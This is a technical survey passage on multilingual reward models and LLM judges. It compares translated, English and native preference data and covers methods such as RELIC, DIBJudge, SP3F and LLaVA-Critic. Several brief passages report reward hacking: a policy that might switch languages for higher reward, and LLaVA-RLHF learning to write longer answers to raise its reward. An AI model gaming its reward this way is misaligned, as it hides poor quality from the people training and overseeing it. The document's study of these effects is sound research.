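The values per token are also strangely high. A model that guessed at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average about 11.8, and a working language model should average far less. Either the calculation differs from the description or it contains an error, so the correlation of 0.81 deserves some caution.

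Two measures that don't use token probabilities also support the uncertainty account. URM predicts five separate qualities of an answer, and Zhou and colleagues treated disagreement among these predictions as uncertainty. This disagreement had a correlation of 0.73 with URM's average scores across languages. For two of the judges, they sampled five written judgements per answer and measured how much the judgements differed in meaning, which gave correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

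Even so, uncertainty can explain only part of the shift. Zhou and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted the score from the total surprise, then added the answer's language as a predictor. Adding language improved the prediction significantly in 15 of 16 combinations of model and category. For Skywork on harder chat, it raised the share of variation in scores that the regression explained from 1.4% to 20.5%.

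If uncertainty itself raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher within the same language. On harder chat, they did in all 23 languages for BTRM, a scalar model based on Qwen 2, but they scored lower in all 23 for URM. The URM result is also evidence against a simple preference for more tokens, at least in that category. Something about the language itself seems to affect the score, but the regressions don't identify what.

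### Whether the translations are a fair yardstick

The comparison assumes that an answer is equally good in every language. Gureja and colleagues, who made M-RewardBench, translated the original English answers into the other 22 languages with Google Translate and had people check the results, although Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as translated entirely by professional human translators.

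Machine translation could affect the scores because evaluators may favor machine-translated text, as GPT-4o did in the translationese tests by Zhang and colleagues. Its preference was strongest in languages with little data, which matches the direction of the shift that Zhou and colleagues found. But the tests by Zhang and colleagues compared two texts within one language, and they don't show that scalar models give translations higher scores.

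Translation may also change an answer's quality. Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected answers, many of them rejected for being harmful or wrong. If a translation softens an insult or leaves out a dangerous detail, a higher score is correct and not a sign of bias.

However, the judges gave the Italian and French translations slightly lower marks than the English originals, so machine translation doesn't raise scores in every language. To explain the whole pattern, it would have to raise scores much more in Hindi than in Italian. One way to check would be to machine-translate the English answers into Hindi and back and see whether their scores rise, but Zhou and colleagues report no such test.

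Some of the shift in the judges' scores may also come from translating their instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) covers four open judges in 27 languages. Giving the instructions in the language of the answer raised some judges' scores and lowered others', even though the answers stayed the same. Translated instructions can't explain the shift in the scalar models, which receive only the prompt and the answer.

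*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) cites some evidence that doesn't depend on parallel translations. Hada and colleagues compared LLM judges with 20,000 judgements by native speakers and found that the LLM judges' scores were systematically too high. This supports the idea that LLM judges can be too generous outside English, but it doesn't show how much of the shift on M-RewardBench is genuine.

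Mahmood and colleagues also show why an outside reference is necessary. They had six language models judge the same software projects in eight languages, on a scale from 0 to 100. In English, GPT-4o's scores were 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's on average, while in Spanish they were 11.3 points lower. To remove such differences without human labels, Mahmood and colleagues take judge $b$'s lead over the average judge in language $\ell$ and subtract its usual lead:

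$$d = (m_{b\ell} - m_{\ell}) - (m_b - m)$$

Here $m_{b\ell}$ is the judge's average score in that language, $m_{\ell}$ is the average of all judges in that language, $m_b$ is the judge's average over all languages, and $m$ is the overall average. The method subtracts $d$ from the judge's scores in that language. On a separate panel of five judges and seven languages from M-RewardBench, this raised agreement with the benchmark's labels from 68.7% to 76.6%.

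But the method can't detect a shift that all judges share. If every judge scores Swahili 5 points too low, both $m_{b\ell}$ and $m_{\ell}$ fall by 5 for Swahili, so no judge's lead changes. Most of Zhou and colleagues' evaluators score Hindi generously, and this is largely a shared shift. Removing such a shift requires human labels or some other trusted reference. Zhou and colleagues use the translated answers as that reference, so if translation changed the quality of the answers, their correction would be wrong by the same amount.

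### Which uses a shift harms

A shift between languages matters whenever someone compares scores across languages. A safety filter with one cut-off will be stricter in some languages than in others. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring answers from a multilingual pool for training will keep too many in the languages that the reward model scores higher. A chatbot's average score may also be higher in Hindi than in English even if its Hindi answers are no better.

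Similar problems have occurred in deployed systems. Zhou and colleagues cite a study finding that Perspective API, a service that detects toxic comments, would moderate about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. Perspective is not a reward model, but it shows the problem that a single threshold for all languages can cause. Separate thresholds for each language can reduce the problem, but they depend on language identification, which is unreliable for text that mixes languages.

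Comparisons within one prompt are safer. If all the best-of-N candidates are in the same language, a constant shift in their scores doesn't change which one wins. A constant shift also cancels in the filtering of preference pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2, which relied on the model's confidence in which answer was better.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO is safe under the same condition, since any constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt cancels out. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues show that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy for the usual training objective, which balances reward against drift from the starting model. A reward model that scores Hindi answers to Hindi prompts 5 points higher therefore needn't distort training.

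This protection disappears if the policy can choose the language of its answer. Take the earlier example of four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and suppose these scores are unbiased. GRPO normalises them to about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so training favours only the last answer. Now suppose the first two answers are in Hindi and the reward model gives Hindi 4 extra points. The scores become 5, 6, 3 and 6, which normalise to about 0, 0.82, −1.63 and 0.82. Training now favours the second answer as strongly as the best one and makes the third less likely, even though the third is better than both Hindi answers.

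The effect could become large over a long training run. At the optimum of the training objective, a bonus of $b$ for answers in Hindi multiplies the probability of a Hindi answer, relative to an English one, by

$$e^{b/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. Real training runs usually stop well short of this optimum, and a starting model that almost never answers English questions in Hindi would give GRPO few Hindi samples to reward.

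Zhou and colleagues warn that policies could learn to switch languages for higher rewards, but they didn't train one to test this. They also translated the prompt and the answer together, so their results don't show how a reward model would score a Hindi answer to an English question, which it might well penalise for the mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the cultural benchmark CARB, came closer to testing this case. They kept each prompt in its original language and had scalar models score the answers in ten languages, using 100 prompts per language. The consistency of the scores varied considerably with the reward model and the language of the prompt. Models that were more accurate overall were also more consistent, but all of them scored some languages differently from others. Developers whose policy can switch languages would need to run this kind of test on their own reward model,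 because pairwise accuracy within each language does not measure differences in scores between languages.

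## English, translated or native preference data

A developer who wants a reward model for Korean can train it on English preference pairs and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to another. The developer can also translate the English pairs into Korean and train on those. The most expensive option is to collect native data, where people write the prompts and answers in Korean and label the Korean text.

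English preference data is plentiful and free of translation errors. Translated data keeps most of that quantity and trains the reward model on the language it will judge. Native data can include what translations lack, such as questions that only Korean speakers ask and mistakes that occur only in Korean. It can also record different preferences, which matter for the values questions in CARB.

### Transfer from English

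Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared English preference data with translated data. They took 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with X-ALMA, a translation model. They trained a separate scalar reward model on each language version, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as base models. Both are multilingual and have 3 billion parameters; an appendix adds results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, translated into the same four languages.

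In each table cell, the first figure is the accuracy of the model trained on English pairs, and the second is the accuracy of the model trained on pairs translated into the test language.

| Test language | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.3 / 75.0 | 78.1 / 75.5 | 80.1 / 81.0 |
| Italian | 79.0 / 73.0 | 79.0 / 75.8 | 80.0 / 79.1 |
| Korean | 71.6 / 67.3 | 72.8 / 68.5 | 73.3 / 72.7 |
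| Chinese | 70.2 / 65.6 | 72.2 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 69.6 |

At 3B, models trained on English data beat those trained on translated data in all eight comparisons. Hong and colleagues summarise the lead as 3 to 4%, and their table gives an average of 4.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. At 7B the average lead is only 0.4 points, and the model trained on Spanish translations has the best average over the four languages, at 77.0 against 76.0 for the English-trained model. The claim that English data is better than translated data therefore depends on the smaller models.

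The lead from English training also depends on the type of question. The English-trained Llama model beats the one trained on Chinese translations by 26.7 points on Chinese reasoning pairs but trails it by 14.0 points on ordinary Chinese chat. Without the reasoning category, the models trained on Chinese translations would lead in Chinese by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen at 3B. English training would still lead in the other three languages.

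The Chinese-trained Llama model scored 52.6% on Chinese reasoning, barely better than guessing, but 86.6% on the English versions of the same pairs. It had evidently learned to judge reasoning but couldn't do so on the Chinese versions. Translation might have damaged program code or mathematical notation in the training pairs, the test pairs or both, which would hurt this category most.

Even when transfer from English succeeds, the model loses a lot of accuracy. English data was the better of the two options at this size, but the English-trained Llama model scored 79.3 in Spanish and 70.2 in Chinese, compared with 90.0 on the original RewardBench.

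### The account from internal representations

Hong and colleagues think English data works well because it disturbs the base model least. To measure this, they took passages that exist in all five languages and ran them through each reward model. For each passage, they stacked the five final hidden states into a matrix and calculated

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \sigma_4 + \sigma_5}$$

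where $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_5$ are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. Singular values measure how strongly the rows extend in each of several independent directions. If the model gave all five versions of a passage the same hidden state, $f$ would be 1. If the five hidden states had equal length and were at right angles to each other, $f$ would be 0.2. A rise in $f$ after training means that the model now represents the languages more alike.

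The English-trained models stayed closest to their base models, and the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards uniformity. The change was larger in Llama, which also lost more accuracy from translated training data. Hong and colleagues argue that the original representations are worth keeping because the base models already encode many languages well. As evidence, they show that the base models' token vectors have similar length distributions across languages, unlike those of two models trained mostly on English.

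This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is a loose correlation across a few models. With Llama, the English-trained model's lead was largest over the Italian-trained model (6.0 points), not the Korean-trained one (4.3). Errors in the translated text could also explain both the change in representations and the lower accuracy. Separating these explanations would require training on native Korean pairs, or limiting the change in representations while training on translated pairs.

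### Whether the comparison is fair

The target-language models in this experiment were trained on translated copies of the English data, so any damage from translation affected only them. The labels also came from the English versions, and an English reward model, ArmoRM, had assigned them in more than half of the original collection. The experiment is a fair test for a developer who has English pairs and is deciding whether to translate them, but it doesn't show that English pairs are better than preferences collected from Korean speakers.

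The test is a translation of an English benchmark, so it measures accuracy on the kinds of questions that the English data covers, which could favour the English-trained models. But the target-language models were trained on translated text, which might raise their scores on translated test pairs. Finding out which effect is larger would require a native test.

The results carry over to training, at least by one measure. Hong and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO. Models trained on the English reward model's choices did better than those trained on the target-language reward model's choices in three languages and equally well in Chinese. GPT-4o judged the answers, so its biases affect the comparison. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) had reported similar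 results for summarization and dialogue, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. A reward model from another language sometimes gave better results than one from the target language, according to both human and model judges.

### Where transfer runs out

Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese have a lot of text for base models to learn from. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with much less text. They translated pairs from three English preference datasets, checked the translations by hand, and scored them with two open scalar models, including Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

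Average accuracy across all combinations of dataset, language and model was 52.7%, and individual results ranged from 43.8% to 62.5%. In Bodo, Skywork scored the unsafe answer to a question about how to hot-wire a car higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64). It separated safe from unsafe answers clearly in English and reasonably well in Hindi. Transfer from English seems to depend on how well the base model already handles the language.

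Ghosal and colleagues tried to improve these reward models without retraining them. Their method, RELIC, puts examples before the prompt, each pairing a good answer with a bad one, from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali. A separate retriever model chooses the examples. To train it, the researchers take an answer in Bodo with a known label, try many examples, and record which one moves the reward model's score furthest in the right direction. The retriever learns to pick such examples for new answers.

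RELIC raised average accuracy to 65.0%. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, a standard retriever averaged 57.8% on one dataset. Training the retriever on good-bad pairs raised the average to 64.3%, adding examples from related languages instead raised it to 64.1%, and doing both raised it to 68.1%.

RELIC still needs some data in the target language, although single answers marked good or bad are enough. Its retriever chooses examples separately for each of the two answers being compared, so it may learn to recognise good answers and select examples that raise their scores. In that case, some of the gain would come from the retriever acting as a small classifier trained on Bodo labels, and the reward model's own understanding of Bodo would have improved less than the accuracy suggests.

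### How the multilingual judges were trained

Most judges described as multilingual combine several kinds of data. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained *M-Prometheus* from Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used the English data of an earlier judge, Prometheus 2, for which GPT-4 wrote answers, scores and explanations. They added 20,000 examples in each of French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, half of them single answers scored from 1 to 5 and half comparisons of two answers. They also added 80,000 rated translations covering eight language pairs.

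Pombal and colleagues call the new examples in the five languages native because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts and answers directly in each language. It wrote answers intended to deserve each mark from 1 to 5. The preference pairs are based on these intended marks, so they don't show what Hindi speakers prefer.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is closer to native preference data, since it contains human preferences in about a dozen languages. NVIDIA used it to train English and multilingual versions of Llama-3.3-Nemotron, a generative reward model. Anugraha and colleagues list about 22,400 training examples for the English version and 40,500 in 13 languages for the multilingual one.

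To train their mR3 judges, Anugraha and colleagues pooled more than 3 million public examples. The pool includes HelpSteer3 and human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models. It also includes a safety dataset and multilingual test questions in general knowledge, mathematics and coding. GPT-4.1 wrote marking criteria for datasets that had none. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, then wrote three verdicts with reasoning for each example, varying the language of the instructions and the reasoning. The researchers kept only examples for which all three verdicts were correct, then dropped those that a smaller model solved in all five attempts. From the remaining 441,199, they selected 100,000 in 72 languages and trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the verdicts and reasoning.

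The filter makes the three versions of the training set comparable because each contains the same examples. It also removes questions that GPT-OSS-120B can't judge in a given language. Such questions are probably more common in languages with little data, so the training set may lack the cases where those languages are hardest.

### Translated against native training data

Pombal and colleagues tested different additions to Prometheus 2's English data, always with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the base model. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks and the correlation with human rankings of literary translations. The last column comes from a best-of-30 test in French, Chinese and Hindi, in which the judge selected from a smaller model's answers. It gives the expected win rate of the selected answers against that model's default answers.

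| Added to the English data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Literary translation | Best-of-30 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6 | 78.2 | 0.28 | 61.4 |
| Translated data, 3 languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 0.22 | 66.5 |
| Native data, 3 languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 0.32 | 68.7 |
| Native data, 5 languages | 66.2 | 77.6 | 0.34 | 66.1 |
| Rated translations | 67.5 | 78.0 | 0.42 | 59.7 |

With three languages, native data beats translated data in every evaluation except M-RewardBench, which is itself translated. However, adding native data to English training raises the MM-Eval score by only 0.2 points, while adding translated data lowers it by 1.8. In the best-of-30 test, both kinds help, and translated data gives most of the improvement. The results support a preference for native data, but not Pombal and colleagues' broader description of translated data as ineffective.

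The comparison also involves different generators, since GPT-4 produced the data that was translated and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the native data. The native examples also contain new prompts, whereas the translated ones repeat content that the judge saw in English. A better generator or more varied prompts could therefore explain some of the native data's advantage. Translating new English examples written by Claude could isolate the effect of translation.

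The choice of base model mattered more than any of these additions, except in the best-of-30 test. With only English training data, a judge based on Mistral 7B scored 54.3 on MM-Eval and one based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6. Judges based on EuroLLM and Aya Expanse, two models designed to be highly multilingual, scored in between. In the best-of-30 test, the four base models differed by less than 3 points, while native data in three languages added more than 7.

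In tests by Anugraha and colleagues, the multilingual version of Nemotron beat the English version by 0.8 points on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, but it also scored 0.9 points higher in English and 1.2 points lower on the Indonesian benchmark IndoPref. More human preference data seems to have made it a slightly better judge overall, with little sign of an extra benefit outside English.

Human preferences may still help in ways these benchmarks don't measure. Anugraha and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, using either Nemotron-Multilingual or their own mR3 to choose the preferred answers. On open-ended requests in 23 languages, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 47.0% with Nemotron and 45.2% with mR3. On a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, training with mR3 gave 68.8%, compared with 66.1% with Nemotron. Nemotron is more than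 three times as large as mR3, so its advantage on open-ended requests can't be attributed to its human preference data alone.

### The language of the rubric and the reasoning

A judge's prompt can mix languages, for example with answers in Basque and the rubric (the marking criteria) in English. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri tested this with English, Spanish and Basque in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026). They trained judges on machine translations of 100,000 marked answers from the original Prometheus data, and either translated the rubrics too or left them in English.

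The first test set, RECON, was built much like the training data, and professional translators corrected its Spanish and Basque versions. When the test used English rubrics, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference marks, while judges trained on fully translated data reached 0.56. Translating the rubric therefore adds work and can make the judge worse.

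English instructions gave a smaller advantage to the judges that Anugraha and colleagues trained. After training, these judges were almost as accurate with translated instructions as with English ones, as long as they still reasoned in English. Judges that reasoned in the language of the answers improved most with training, and became more accurate than the untrained models were when reasoning in English.

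Reasoning in the user's language also lets speakers check it. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 3. For factual correctness, mR3's reasoning in the speaker's language averaged 2.78, compared with 2.06 for the untrained Qwen3. The speakers also rated the training data, where reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B wrote directly in their language averaged 2.87 and reasoning translated from English averaged 2.78. This difference is small given how much the ratings varied, but it is consistent with Pombal and colleagues' finding that training on translated explanations gave poor results.

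The order of the training data also seems to matter. Anugraha and colleagues tried random order, English first (which might teach the task before the languages), sorting by difficulty, and mixtures of these. Going from easy to hard worked best on held-out HelpSteer3 examples. They judged difficulty first by how consistently the smaller model had solved an example, then by the example's length.

### When translated data helps, and when training hurts

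Unlike Hong and colleagues, the Basque study found that judges trained on translations into the target language did better in that language than judges trained only on English. On RECON, judges trained on Spanish translations had an average correlation of 0.77 with the reference marks in Spanish, compared with 0.66 for the English-only judges. In Basque, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.64. Training on all three languages gave the highest correlations in Spanish (0.79) and Basque (0.77), although this training set was three times as large. In English, adding the other languages lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.79.

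Even so, a base model adapted to the language may help more than training data in it. Zubiaga and colleagues trained Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, on English examples, and the original Llama on Basque translations. On the Basque test, Latxa's correlation was 0.76 and Llama's was 0.72.

These results come from test data built in the same way as the training data. The second test set, FLASK, is out-of-distribution. It has a different design, and human annotators scored it. On FLASK, training improved a small judge but made a large one worse. The table gives correlations with the human scores for two sizes of Latxa, before and after training on all three languages.

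| Test language | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Basque | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Another table in the same paper gives lower figures for the untrained 70B model (0.52, 0.42 and 0.37), which would shrink the losses but not remove them. On RECON, the same training improved the 70B model in every language, so a developer who tested only on similar data would have missed the losses.

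With each pass through the training data, the large model gave the top mark of 5 more often. Its correlation with human marks rose slightly for conciseness and readability, but fell for logical correctness, factual accuracy and harmlessness. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the large model could already judge and that training made it overconfident. The synthetic marks may be part of the reason, since the model was trained on marks from GPT-4 but tested against human ones. The correlations fell in English as well, so translation can't be the whole explanation.

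M-Prometheus also did poorly on this test despite its native training data, with correlations of 0.34 in English and 0.23 in Basque. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model with no special training as a judge, did best, with correlations of 0.68 in English and 0.61 in Basque.

### Giving the judge an English reference answer

A judge model that is weak in Swahili may still identify which of two Swahili solutions is closer to a correct English solution. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, use this idea in a training method called SP3F. They call the English reference answer privileged information because only the judge receives it, not the model being trained.

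A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first trains on translated solutions to mathematics problems in 18 languages. In the second stage, the model writes eight answers to each problem. GPT-4o-mini compares every pair in both orders, which reduces position bias, and picks the answer whose meaning is closer to the English reference. An answer's reward from this judge is its share of wins against the other seven, so an answer that wins five comparisons gets 5/7. Further rewards depend on whether the final result is correct, the format is right and at least 70% of the text is in the right language.

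Using the share of wins as the reward also handles circular preferences. A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Each answer has one win and one loss, so all three get a reward of 0.5. Sutawika and colleagues report that the English reference made these circles less common and helped the judge recognise sound reasoning even when the final result was wrong.

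Adding the judge to the automatic rewards raised accuracy from 65.3% to 72.5% on simple word problems and from 44.5% to 56.8% on harder mathematics. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on reading comprehension and 2.4 points on general knowledge. These changes are the combined effect of adding the judge and its reference.

The method requires a good English answer, but not native preference data or a judge that is strong in the target language. Good English answers exist for mathematics problems, but for a question about etiquette at a Korean funeral, the response that most closely matches an English answer could be the wrong one to reward.

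### Judges that prefer translationese

Translation leaves traces in a text, such as English word order or unusually literal phrases, which linguists call translationese. A judge that prefers such text may reward a system for sounding translated. Zhang and colleagues, who built DIBJudge, measured this preference with their pairs of human-written texts and round-trip machine translations. They took 200 examples in each of 30 languages from the reading comprehension dataset Belebele, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. The severity of the bias is

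$$S = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks the machine version in both orders}}{\text{pairs in which the judge picks the same version in both orders}}$$

Suppose a judge picks the machine version of 60 texts in both orders, the human version of 90 in both orders, and a different version of the other 50 when the order is swapped. The severity is then 60/150, or 40%. Leaving out the 50 inconsistent pairs separates a preference for machine text from position bias. But a judge can have a severity of 40% whether its choices are consistent on nearly all pairs or on very few.

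The measure also assumes that the human text is always better. That is reasonable when machine translation has garbled a passage, but less so when the passage comes back almost unchanged. Because Belebele has the same passages in every language, many of its human-written texts are presumably human translations. The test would then compare machine translation with human translation and might miss part of the difference between translated and original writing.

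Zhang and colleagues looked for features that predict when GPT-4o picks the machine version. One is closeness to English, for which they compare a text's hidden states with the average hidden states of English text. The other is predictability, measured as the average surprise per token when a language model has already seen the text in English:

$$\text{CSS}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{\text{en}}, x_{<t})$$

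Here $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English version and $T$ is the number of tokens. The machine version won more often when it was closer to English than the human version, and when it was more predictable. These are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to trace the bias to particular training data. They suspect that training on translated or synthetic text strengthens it.

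If so, translated preference data could have a drawback that accuracy on translated pairs doesn't measure. When both answers in a pair are translations, the label can't directly train the judge to prefer translated text, but training on such pairs may still make the judge more familiar with it. A dataset that pairs translated chosen answers with native rejected ones would train that preference directly.

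### How DIBJudge separates the bias from quality

DIBJudge tries to remove these two features from the information the judge uses. It encodes the input $X$ twice, into a representation $Z_r$ for judging and a representation $Z_b$ for the bias. With $Y$ for the correct verdict and $S$ now for the two suspect features, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y; Z_r) + \beta\, I(X; Z_r) - \gamma\, I(S; Z_b) + \lambda\, I(Z_r; Z_b)$$

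The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much information one quantity gives about the other, and $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the weight of each term. The first term rewards $Z_r$ for containing the information needed for the verdict. The second penalises it for containing anything else about the input, which is why the method is called an information bottleneck. The third term makes $Z_b$ capture closeness to English and predictability, and the fourth penalises overlap between the two representations.

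None of these terms can be calculated exactly, so DIBJudge uses substitutes. For the bottleneck, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in $Z_r$, draws the number at random from that distribution, and pays a penalty of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

With a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the number is pure noise and the penalty is 0. The penalty rises to about 2.3 when the mean is 2 and the spread is 0.5, because the number then carries a clear signal. Training keeps a signal only if the improvement in the verdicts outweighs the penalty.

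The bottleneck alone might keep the wrong signals, because a simple shortcut such as predictability can take little information to encode. Small additional networks therefore train the second representation, $Z_b$, to match texts with their English counterparts and to predict how probable a text is. Another penalty pushes the correlations between the numbers in $Z_r$ and those in $Z_b$ towards zero. This penalty affects only linear relationships, so some information about the bias could remain in $Z_r$ in nonlinear form. After training, the judge uses $Z_r$ and discards $Z_b$.

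Zhang and colleagues report that DIBJudge substantially reduces the bias on their translationese tests and also improves ordinary accuracy. DIBJudge used the same training data as mR3. Its 8-billion-parameter version scores 3.0 points higher than mR3's on M-RewardBench, 2.7 higher on MM-Eval and 0.5 higher in English, although the two models' scores come from separate papers.

The larger gains outside English are consistent with the method removing a language-related shortcut. But M-RewardBench barely tests for this shortcut, because both answers in each pair are translated. Some of the gain there probably comes from something else, perhaps the bottleneck's general tendency to discard irrelevant detail.

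### Which option suits which language

For languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish and Chinese, English preference data and a strong multilingual base model are a sensible starting point for a scalar reward model. Translating the data made small models worse and had little effect at 7B. For judges that assign scores, the Basque study supports adding translated examples and keeping the rubrics in English, if the material being judged is similar to the judge's training data. Native examples seem better than translated ones for selecting answers, but the evidence comes mainly from one ablation with two different data generators.

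For a language such as Basque, the first priority is a base model that works well in that language. If that model is small, translated training data in several languages helps. A large model may do better without further training when the answers it will evaluate differ from the available training data.

For Bodo or Santali, transfer from English gives accuracy close to chance. Labelled examples from related languages raise it, but the average of 65% is still low for filtering data or guiding training. For questions with known answers, an English reference answer is a promising alternative, although SP3F's results on its 18 training languages don't show whether GPT-4o-mini could use one to judge answers in Bodo.

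The results conflict mainly on translated data, which lowered accuracy in Hong and colleagues' small models but raised correlations in the Basque study. Hong and colleagues trained scalar models on pairs and tested them on a separate benchmark, while the Basque study trained judges to give marks and found the advantage on a test built like the training data. Pombal and colleagues similarly suspect that Hercule, a judge other researchers had trained on translated data, did well in earlier work because its test set was also translated.

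None of these experiments trains the same reward model separately on equal numbers of English pairs, translated pairs and pairs labelled by native speakers, then tests all three versions on native material. Without that comparison, the main argument for paying native speakers is that translated data is known to miss some things, such as the cultural preferences in CARB.

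## LLaVA-Critic and its successor

A scalar reward model gives only a number, whereas a critic writes its verdict and reasons as text, so a user can change the criteria by changing the prompt. A general vision-language model can also do this when prompted to judge, but a critic has been trained on examples of evaluation.

*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a general open model, with LLaVA-Critic-7B, the same model after critic training. In one example, the image is a handwritten seven. One answer calls it a seven, and the other calls it a sketch of a line in the shape of a cross. LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose the second answer, and its explanation was that the image shows a cross. LLaVA-Critic-7B chose the first, as the human annotator did. The general model also often declared a tie on one benchmark and often gave a score of 6 on another, whatever the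 answer.

### Two forerunners

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built a scalar reward model from LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, and used the reward model to train LLaVA-RLHF. They collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. Annotators first picked the answer with fewer hallucinations (claims that the image doesn't support), and considered helpfulness only if the answers tied.

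The reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues gave it written information about the image, such as five captions. If a caption mentions a parked motorcycle, the reward model can reject an answer that describes a rider by comparing the two texts. The added text may well improve the model's scores, but it also makes them depend less on the image, and a user's new photograph comes without captions.

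Without the captions, training raised the system's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 86.3 to 93.4. Its score on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination, stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues think the system had learned to get high rewards by writing longer answers. With the captions, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. That version also penalised long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known solution, so the captions may account for only part of the improvement.

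Prometheus-Vision (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was the first open vision-language model trained specifically as an evaluator. Lee and colleagues started from 5,000 images and had GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, write 15,000 scoring rubrics. GPT-4V also wrote 150,000 answers, each meant to deserve a particular mark from 1 to 5, and feedback on each answer. Lee and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 to write the feedback and the mark.

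On 15 questions from LLaVA-Bench, the 13-billion-parameter version's scores had a correlation of 0.639 with human scores. On all 60 questions, its scores had a correlation of 0.786 with GPT-4V's. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) The model did worse on charts and other text-heavy images, which were rare in its training data.

Lee and colleagues also tested the text-only GPT-4, which received a caption in place of the image. Its correlation with GPT-4V was 0.712 on LLaVA-Bench, and it was well ahead of Prometheus-Vision on two of the three sets of short visual questions. All the judges received a reference answer, so they could score responses largely by comparing them with that answer. High agreement on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a judge uses the image.

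### The training data for LLaVA-Critic

LLaVA-Critic's training set contains 46,000 images and about 113,000 samples. In 72,782 of these, the critic scores a single answer. To build them, Xiong and colleagues took images and questions from eight public datasets, covering everyday conversation, images with text, medicine and other areas. Most of the answers came from VLFeedback, a collection of answers by 12 vision-language models. The instructions for the judge came from seven benchmarks that already used GPT models as judges. GPT-4o then scored each answer and explained the score, sometimes using a reference answer it had also written.

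The other 40,100 samples are comparisons of two answers:

| Source | Pairs | Origin of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback, average ratings more than 0.6 apart | 20,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| VLFeedback, identical ratings (ties) | 5,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | human comparisons |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | human corrections of a model's answer |

Only about 13% of the whole training set therefore relies on human judgement. Li and colleagues also found text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that predict the label without the image, in VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

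GPT-4o received each pair with its label and wrote reasons for the preference. In one sample, two answers describe a small train in a park. The first says it has six cars, and the second says four red cars. The judge has to look at the picture to tell which number is right. GPT-4o also praised the second answer for avoiding repetition, which a judge could assess from the text alone. Training on such reasons teaches the critic to use both the picture and the text.

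Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision on this data for one pass. The loss is the usual one for language models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid v, p, w_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $p$ is the evaluation prompt with the question and answers, and $w_t$ is the $t$-th token of the verdict and explanation that the critic should write. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss covers every word of the explanation. Since explanations are much longer than verdicts, most of the loss probably comes from them.

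In the comparison samples, the verdict comes before the reasons. A language model generates text in order, so the reasons can't influence the verdict. They may help a reader check it, but they don't show how the critic reached it.

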